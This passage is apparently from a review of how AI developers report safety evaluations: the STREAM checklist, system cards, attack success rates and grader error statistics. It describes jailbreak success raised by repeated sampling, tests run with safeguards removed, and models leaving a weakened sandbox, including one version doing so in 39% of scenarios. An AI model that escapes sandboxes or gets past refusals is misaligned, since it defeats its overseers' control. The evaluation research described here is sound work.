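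Long or scattered documentation also takes readers' time. Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with the AI agent's. The agent found relevant information that they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it missed information that they had found on eight and returned some irrelevant material. If specialists looking for particular facts overlook this many, ordinary readers will probably overlook more.

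Another objection is that an entry can be too vague to be useful, such as one stating that a language model is capable of "text generation". Gebru and colleagues tried to prevent this by wording their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Wan and colleagues defined more precisely what earns a point. *AI Data Development* (2025) goes further by scoring datasheets, with one point for a clear answer, none for a vague one and minus one for a missing one. This gives authors a reason to be specific, although a datasheet with ten clear and ten missing answers would score the same as one with 20 vague ones.

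The most serious objection is that companies decide what goes into their own reports. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. For instance, a company might report only tests it ran with safeguards switched on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Mitchell and colleagues proposed using cards alongside other checks, such as third-party audits.

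An outside index helps somewhat, because it covers the same questions for every company and shows what each one left out. But Wan and colleagues score whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, including the data and computing power that other companies are most secretive about. However, IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and companies that spend far more on a leading model have more to protect. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies more open on many of these topics, and they suggest that governments consider intervening.

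## How fully do AI developers report their tests for dangerous capabilities?

Leading developers publish results from these tests but leave out much of what readers need to interpret them. The best evidence concerns tests for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. Researchers wrote a checklist for these tests, similar to CONSORT, and scored three model reports from 2025 against it. Even the better-documented tests in those reports met only about half of the applicable criteria. Some 2026 reports give more detail, but gaps remain.

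### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What developers should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test relates to, which scores would be evidence for or against that capability, and a sample question with an answer |
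| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and limits |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
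| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there were none and what replaces them |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, expected improvements, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Developers describe either human graders or an automated grader, with three criteria for each. They also describe either a human baseline (three criteria) or a substitute for it (two). Only 19 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline, because the test needs no grader's judgement and the substitute has one fewer criterion than the baseline.

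Readers can learn little from a score unless they know what it is evidence of. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer gives a model multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. It decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the average for science students, would rule out expert-level ability. The questions are much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be able to do that work. But a model that passes might still be of little use in a laboratory, so a high score only calls for further tests. Without this explanation, a reader could easily take a score of 70% as proof of danger.

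Another of their invented examples shows how much elicitation can change a score. A model averages 47% under standard conditions. With extra software to help it work through the task, higher limits on time and length, and the best of five attempts, it scores 64%. If the threshold were 60%, the developer could truthfully publish either figure, and its choice would determine whether readers concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

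Developers should also state which safeguards were active, because a model that refuses to answer can appear to lack the knowledge being tested. Removing the safeguards doesn't always reveal the model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that removed them had made it less capable. They recommend testing both versions.

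Each criterion has a minimum level and a full-credit level. To reach the minimum on one criterion, for example, a developer must state which results or other evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Assessors give one point for full credit, half a point for the minimum and nothing for less.

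Developers can sometimes earn full credit under STREAM for a step they skipped. For example, if they never checked an automated grader against human experts, they only need to give a brief explanation. *Nature*'s checklist worked similarly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can follow STREAM even if its tests are highly flawed, and they warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

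They are strict in other respects. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, and they count only what is in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for human expert scores that appear in a benchmark's original paper but not in the model report. This rule spares readers a search, but it means that some of the "missing" information is publicly available elsewhere.

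The process behind STREAM was much smaller than the one behind CONSORT 2025. Three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The experts did not vote in repeated rounds, as they would in a Delphi survey. Five people then tried out a near-final version on two model reports, and the authors clarified the wording where needed.

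Experts consulted on the list flagged some criteria as potentially sensitive, and McCaslin and colleagues adapted or removed them. They also tried to limit the extra work for companies' safety teams. STREAM is therefore a compromise between what readers need and what developers might accept. If details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can instead include a third-party attestation, which is a statement by an independent body that has seen them.

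### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers have since replaced all three models, but this appears to be the only published STREAM assessment of real model reports.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

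Reed and colleagues also recorded, for each criterion, the best rating that any test in any of the reports had achieved. Together, the developers had at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. No single test came close to that combined score, but it shows that much of the information missing from one developer's reports was of a kind that a competitor already published. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no confidence intervals.

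None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the conditions that would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

The Claude 4 report shows why a sample question matters. It included a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", which Anthropic described only in general terms. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a vague summary would count as a correct answer. One question with the dangerous details blacked out would have clarified a good deal, and OpenAI had published redacted examples in 2024. Anthropic did give the number of questions, which lets readers estimate how precise a score is. With 33 questions, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

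Two of the three researchers separately rated most of the tests and wrote down their reasons, though only one made the initial ratings for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

This procedure is careful, but all three assessors had also co-written STREAM. Knowing what each criterion was supposed to mean probably made their ratings more consistent, but they also had an interest in showing that the standard was needed. They concede that reasonable people could disagree with some ratings. The paper itself doesn't report how often the first two raters agreed, although STREAM asks developers to report this when people grade a test.

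The three companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the low scores don't show that they ignored it. The scores also don't represent the whole industry, because Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their unusual detail. Some other companies had published too little to assess, or no report at all.

Some omissions made a model's ability hard to judge. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison was unfair because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a caption, but readers who look only at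 the chart could miss it.

### One virology test, two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with others, measures how well a model can solve problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. In the easier format, the model picks the one correct answer from several options. In the harder format, which SecureBio recommends, it must identify every correct option. With five options, a random guess succeeds one time in five in the easier format and about one time in thirty in the harder one.

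The choice of format changed what the test showed about o3 and its predecessor, o1:

| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI's report included only the first row, which suggested that o3 was no better at this than o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, and o3 scored nine points higher.

Reed and colleagues suggest that better models may no longer have been able to score higher on the easier format. That is possible, although 59% is far from a perfect score. Chance could also have hidden a real difference, which readers could not easily judge because OpenAI gave no confidence intervals. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test, with slightly different questions.

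OpenAI stated that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not warn readers in the report that the format could affect the comparison, and most would not have known this.

In its o3 report, OpenAI clearly disclosed that it had changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. It explained that the change made the test harder and more realistic, so readers knew not to compare o3's score directly with scores on the original version.

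### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Mythos 5.2 has since succeeded, has a long section on chemical and biological risks. The section mainly assesses whether the model crosses a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare specialists now needed to develop new weapons of mass harm. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it.

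The card still has no sample question in this section. It refers readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of three of the tests, which would earn no credit under STREAM's single-document rule.

Anthropic sets a level of "notable" performance for each automated test. Only the last two tests in the table concern CB-2. The first three concern known weapons, for which Anthropic already treats the model as potentially dangerous.

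| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |
| Designing and modelling RNA sequences | Above 75% of human participants; a second level, above the best one | Above the first level |
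| Predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Better |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold, although the model reached a notable level on both relevant tests. Anthropic considers success on these tests necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous capability. It relied mainly on experts who had worked with the model and found that it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave overconfident estimates. Readers can infer that a model without these faults might cross the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't say how much better the experts' ratings would have had to be, or how it would weigh them against the test scores. The card therefore gives thresholds for individual tests but no clear condition that would have overturned the conclusion.

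Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. That may be hard for something like strategic judgement. But STREAM doesn't require a binding numerical rule, and Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative set of results that the developer could later reconsider.

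Anthropic describes elicitation in more detail for some tests than for others. For the RNA task, it gives a two-hour limit on tool use, a budget of one million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the available hardware and software, and the number of attempts (eight). It gives similar details for the task on virus shells. It doesn't provide the full prompts, and for the virology tests it gives neither token limits nor the number of attempts.

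Even partial details can let outsiders criticize a test usefully. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls below CB-2 but argues that Anthropic may have underestimated the model's ability on the RNA task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens, which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. At the wages they cite, $150 to $250 an hour, the gap would be larger, at six to fifteen times. They ask Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show how its score changes with the budget.

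Anthropic ran the RNA task with a larger budget of two million tokens and 24 hours, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But Anthropic also gave the model eight earlier attempts to learn from, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger budget.

The card also leaves unclear which version of the model produced some of the scores. It first states that Anthropic ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it states that several scores on the virology and DNA tests come from an earlier version with safeguards removed, which Anthropic used because the model often refused to answer. Using such a version is sensible, but Anthropic doesn't specify which scores came from it. Labeling the version used in each test, as STREAM recommends, would have exposed the inconsistency.

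Anthropic was more careful about a change to the Virology Capabilities Test. It had updated its set-up to support newer models' settings for how long they think, and it reported two earlier models' scores under both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old set-up, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 under the new one. Readers could not have seen this reversal from the new scores alone. It shows that a gap of three or four points on this test is weak evidence of which model knows more virology.

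### Results that depend on human judgement

STREAM does not fully cover the tests that matter most to Anthropic's conclusion. It applies to benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous behaviour, or for uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

Benchmarks have become less informative as models have improved. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average, so the human baseline can no longer help rule out a dangerous capability. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded all of SecureBio's expert human scores on tests of biological knowledge. To argue that such models are still not dangerous, developers have to rely more on evidence of how well people perform when using the models.

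The card on Mythos 5.1 gives a fair amount of information about this work, including the rating scales and a chart with a dot for every expert's rating. Two chemistry experts found the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic doesn't explain why they differed. With so few experts, one unusually strict or lenient person can change the overall impression.

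Another exercise compared five teams that had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team had a biologist and a specialist in using language models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that generalists with AI can largely make up for a lack of expertise.

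A comparison of two teams with three is weak support for that conclusion, because it could easily miss a substantial difference. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the card doesn't describe any team that attempted it without the model.

For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues direct developers to CONSORT and SPIRIT, existing clinical trial checklists whose items on assignment, sample size and blinding apply to studies of people using chatbots as well as to drug trials. They add provisional advice, such as explaining how the researchers chose the task and whether they consulted experts.

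### Other reports from 2026

A full account of elicitation is a realistic demand. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a fairly small model for writing software, comes much closer to providing one. For this model and three other openly available ones, Meta lists the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the randomness settings and the maximum answer length. It tried several prompts and reported the highest score in each area. In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts per task, 15 minutes per attempt and two basic tools.

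These details make the report's weaknesses easier to see. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 tasks in one hacking test, while the other models solved between 7 and 11. Meta gives no confidence interval for this result. If the 40 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, the interval would run from about 14% to 40%, which is far too wide to rank the models.

Meta also did not test what happens if someone retrains the model to be more harmful. It says it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, which is a weak assumption for a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta acknowledges that such retraining deserves study and plans to include it in future.

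Its main conclusion is that the model adds no serious risk beyond that of other openly available models. STREAM allows comparisons with more capable models when there is no human baseline, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each developer shows only that its model is no worse than the last few, models can become dangerous without any report showing a worrying increase.

Meta's openness may not be a good guide to what other companies will disclose. Because the model's weights are public, outsiders can rerun the public tests, so Meta probably has less to gain from secrecy than the developer of a private model.

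Comparing results across reports remains difficult. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns readers generally not to compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The card also has a dated list of corrections, including one to health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. This is good practice, because silent corrections would leave readers unsure which version to trust.

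Anthropic states in a footnote on the release page for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that different companies' scores on one cybersecurity benchmark come from different tasks. Without the footnote, readers would assume that all the models had been tested on the same tasks.

Outside testers sometimes supply details about the model version. SecureBio stated that it tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio says it had access to several versions and presents results for the one OpenAI identified as representative of the planned release and for a variant without the usual refusals.

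### Has reporting improved?

In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but they did not measure this. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for any 2026 report. The examples from Anthropic and Meta show what some developers now disclose, but they are too few to establish a trend.

Broader scoring systems can give a much more favourable picture. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang's *AI Transparency Atlas* automatically scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. It gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80% for compliance, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100 in the same year. The two projects used different criteria and may not have covered the same models. Neither score shows whether a reader could interpret a particular test. Even in the *Atlas*, the largest gaps concerned safety,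 and developers lost the most points on disclosure about deceptive behaviour.

There is also little sign that STREAM has become a common standard. Researchers cite it, for example in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), but a citation doesn't show that any developer has used the checklist. A review of security research, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), found no reporting standard for evaluations of language models. Its authors say their search was not exhaustive, but they would probably have found a well-established standard.

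McCaslin and colleagues think extending STREAM to other risks, such as cyberattacks, would be relatively straightforward. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a broader template for reporting tests of general-purpose models. For models that companies use internally, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for the risk reports that California, New York and the European Union expect.

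STREAM applies only to tests that appear in a model report, so a developer could score well on it while leaving out the most worrying results. Developers following *Evaluation Cards*, one of the general formats, would have to say whether they had tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and explain how they dealt with the risk of selective reporting. As with unpublished drug trials, though, readers could verify their answers only if someone outside the company had a list of all the tests it ran.

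## What must be reported for a safety result on a private model to be understood and compared?

A safety result is interpretable if a reader who can't rerun the test can still tell what the developer measured and what outcome would have counted against its claim. Two results are comparable if differences in method cannot explain the difference in scores. A developer can make its own result interpretable by disclosing enough about the test, but for results to be comparable, developers also have to run the test in the same way, or at least test a common reference model.

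### What a comparison requires

Researchers often report how well a method gets past a model's refusals as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the method works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates are invalid. In one of its examples, researchers reported that their own method worked for 89% of requests to Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, while an established method worked for 31%. They had generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and picked the one that looked most harmful, but had generated only one answer to each request with the established method.

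If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will be harmful. The extra attempts alone could therefore explain much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

The paper described its set-up well enough for Chouldechova and colleagues to see what each figure meant and that the two were not comparable, but it did not give enough detail for a valid comparison. Such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records, so Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments.

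They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The figures must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Full disclosure lets readers check whether two results meet these conditions, but it can't make the results meet them.

A shared protocol can make safety results on private models comparable, though developers first have to decide what to hold constant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is a guide for outside testers from a group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but allows more variation in how testers obtain them. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so a tester who wants to know what each model can do at its best may need different prompts.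 To compare the models fairly, the tester would then put the same amount of elicitation effort into each, such as the same number of staff hours and attempts, and report that amount.

When developers use different protocols, testing a common reference model can show how much the protocols affect the results. For example, two developers measuring how often their models comply with harmful requests could both also test the same openly available model.

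| | Developer's own model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20% | 10% |
| Developer B | 30% | 30% |

Developer A's model gave twice as many harmful answers as the reference model did on the same test, while B's model gave the same number as the reference model. A's model seems safer if readers see only the first column, but the reference model gave three times as many harmful answers on B's test as on A's, so B probably used a tougher test or a stricter grader.

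This adjustment works only if the change of method affects all models alike, and it may not. When Anthropic updated its set-up for the Virology Capabilities Test, one model's score rose and another's fell. A reference model is therefore more useful for detecting a difference in method than for correcting for it. Its weights should be public so that both developers can be sure they are testing the same version.

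### A minimum list

Several groups have written guidance on what testers should report. STREAM covers benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. The international network's guide covers automated tests more generally. Canada's AI safety institute, a member of the same network, sets out broader principles in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The paper proposes that all testers report the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest.

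The list below combines this guidance with a few additions. Items marked "Established" already appear in STREAM or one of the network's two documents. The additions are marked "Inference."

| What to report | Misreading it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, and what result would have overturned it | Treating any score as support for the developer's conclusion | Established |
| The exact model version, and how it differs from the released one | Applying a result for an early version to the product | Version established; Vishwarupe and colleagues propose covering later changes |
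| The safeguards active during the test | Mistaking a blocked answer for a lack of ability | Established |
| Prompts, tools, limits and number of attempts | Mistaking a weak effort for a weak model | Established |
| The number of test items, how the developer chose them, and an example | Assuming that the items match the danger in the claim | Established |
| The grader, and how often it misses harm or raises false alarms | Mistaking the grader's errors for the model's behaviour | Checking the grader is established; Chouldechova and colleagues propose separate error rates for each model |
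| Counts and a confidence interval | Mistaking chance for a difference between models | Established |
| A baseline | Being unable to tell whether a score is high or low | Established; the common reference model is an inference |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Assuming that it would behave the same way in real use | Established if testers notice signs; reporting how they looked, even if they found none, is an inference |
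| All tests run, including those dropped | Mistaking a selection of results for all of them | Keeping records is established; publishing the list is an inference |

Calling an item "established" means only that informed people recommend it. As with most CONSORT items, nobody has shown that reporting it leads readers to better conclusions. Much of the guidance also has a narrow scope. The network's guide explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), and of how a model tends to behave. Applying its advice to a test of whether a model obeys restrictions therefore goes beyond its stated scope, although most of the reasoning still applies.

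The list omits the Canadian institute's item on conflicts of interest because a developer that tests its own model has an obvious conflict. Outside testers should state theirs. For example, METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities, states in its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

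### The claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish a descriptive claim, such as a model's score on a benchmark, from a claim that the model is safe enough. A reader can accept the descriptive claim and still reject the claim about safety. They propose that authors submit a list of every claim that a model is safe enough, stating each claim's scope and the evidence someone would need to evaluate it.

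Safety reports often omit the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on model reports, complains about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. He quotes passages describing a biology exercise that teams completed with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's work has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

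Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold for help with new weapons, but he asks what higher number would have crossed it. Readers can see that one measure has nearly doubled, but without an answer they can't tell whether another doubling would matter. A rough answer would be enough, such as saying that Anthropic would have reconsidered if two teams had scored at least 6 for feasibility.

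### The model and its safeguards

Outsiders often test a version that the developer later changes. METR dates its conclusions on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the release, and mentions that a later METR report calls the same version "Model 3 Early". Readers can therefore see that both documents concern the same early version. Only Anthropic can say what changed afterwards, so a full report would include a sentence on those changes.

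Model labels can also be wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The names are easy to confuse because both refer to the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains of their successors. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

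The safeguards can also determine which model answers. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, the older Claude Opus 5 answers it, and blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Suppose a tester sends Fable 5.2 100 hard biology questions and the filter blocks 60 of them. Opus 5 answers those 60, so the score mixes two models' abilities. It might be a reasonable measure of what an ordinary user could obtain, but it would be a poor measure of Fable 5.2's own knowledge.

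Testing without safeguards can mislead in the opposite direction. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one comparison of agents. Anthropic ran that test without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, which might have stopped many of those requests. A reader who overlooked this might conclude that the product complies most readily. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used another version of the model, with reduced safety training. Anthropic discloses the version used in both cases, and readers need this information for each score because scores from different versions measure different things.

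### Attempts and effort

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each request. The chance that it gives none in 100 independent requests is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. If a report leaves out the number of requests, the 1% and 63% figures seem to describe very different models.

Readers can't always convert one figure into the other, because the calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of getting compliance on each attempt. Another model might always comply with one request in 100 and never with the rest. Its average is also 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request it would still have complied with only 1% of the requests.

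Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real data when they varied the settings that control how random Llama 2's answers are. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose as randomness increased. That rate rose because many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working on each attempt.

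In another experiment, they repeated 160 requests 50 times each, with no special technique, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised techniques in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that technique's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

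The right number of attempts depends on the claim. A single attempt fairly represents a user who gets a harmful answer by accident, but someone determined to misuse the model will try many times. Developers should therefore report the success rate for one attempt and for a stated larger number. Showing how the chance of success varies between requests would also help.

Effort includes how long a model reasons before answering, as well as how many attempts it gets. Many models have a setting for reasoning length, and readers can't assume that more reasoning produces a higher score. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 to say that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, at "high" effort rather than "max", as the card first said. The network's guide also warns that companies hosting the same model may run it in ways that affect its ability, so testers should name the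 provider.

If testers adjust a prompt until it works well on the test questions, the final score partly reflects luck with those questions. The network advises testers to develop prompts on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and calculate the final score only on the rest. It also wants them to record which settings they tried and discarded. A report should at least state whether the people who chose the prompts had already seen the questions used for the final score.

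### Test items

Readers need to know how developers selected the test items because a score on deliberately hard tasks means something different from a score on typical ones. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model did too well to establish a limit, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so. Without this explanation, some readers might have taken the model's failures on some tasks as evidence that METR had found the limit.

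Example items can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of attacks on models. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about politics, and they judged that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study reported an attack success rate of more than 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and presented it as a weakness in their safeguards, but the models may have been right to answer many of the requests.

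For dangerous subjects, the example can be a redacted or invented one.

### The grader

A grader can miss harmful answers or raise false alarms, and when harmful answers are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The grader catches 80% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

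| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Passed by the grader | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true rate of harm is 1%, but the measured rate is 2.8%, and about seven in ten of the flagged answers are harmless. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 2.4%, and it would still be 2% for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

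If readers know the grader's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, that is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 1%. But at low rates, a small error in the specificity can change the result a lot. If the specificity were 97%, the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible. A developer who checked the grader on 200 harmless answers and found four false alarms would estimate its specificity at 98%, with a confidence interval from about 95% to 99%, which is too imprecise for a model that rarely does harm.

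A better solution is for people to read every flagged answer, plus a random sample of those the grader passed. In this example, they would read 278 flagged answers and discard the 198 false alarms. The sample would give a rough estimate of how many harmful answers the grader missed.

A grader that makes different errors on different models can make equally safe models appear to differ in safety. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the grader catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

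Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two graders often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. A single accuracy figure would not reveal this, so they recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each model.

### Counts and uncertainty

The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. When developers compare two models, they should give an interval for the difference itself, because overlap between the models' separate intervals is only a rough guide. A model that answered 94 correctly would have an interval from about 88% to 97%, which overlaps slightly with the first model's, yet the 11-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

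Rare behaviour requires much larger samples. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured how often models went outside the limits of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. A standard formula gives the number of independent scenarios per model needed to detect a true difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

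*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% takes about 120,000 scenarios per model, but about 20 per model would be enough to distinguish 3.1% from 39%.

With 1,000 scenarios per model, the confidence interval for the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would run from 1.7 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 1.3 points in favour of Opus 5.5. A reader could reasonably conclude that the two models did about equally well on this test and that both did far better than Mythos 5. Nobody needs to run 120,000 scenarios, because a difference of 0.2 points would hardly matter even if it were real.

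The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. Running 100 scenarios 50 times each produces 5,000 results, but if a model always fails the same three scenarios, those results contain little more information than 100 single runs. Reports should give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs. A paired comparison could need fewer scenarios if both models faced the same ones, because some scenarios are harder than others for every model.

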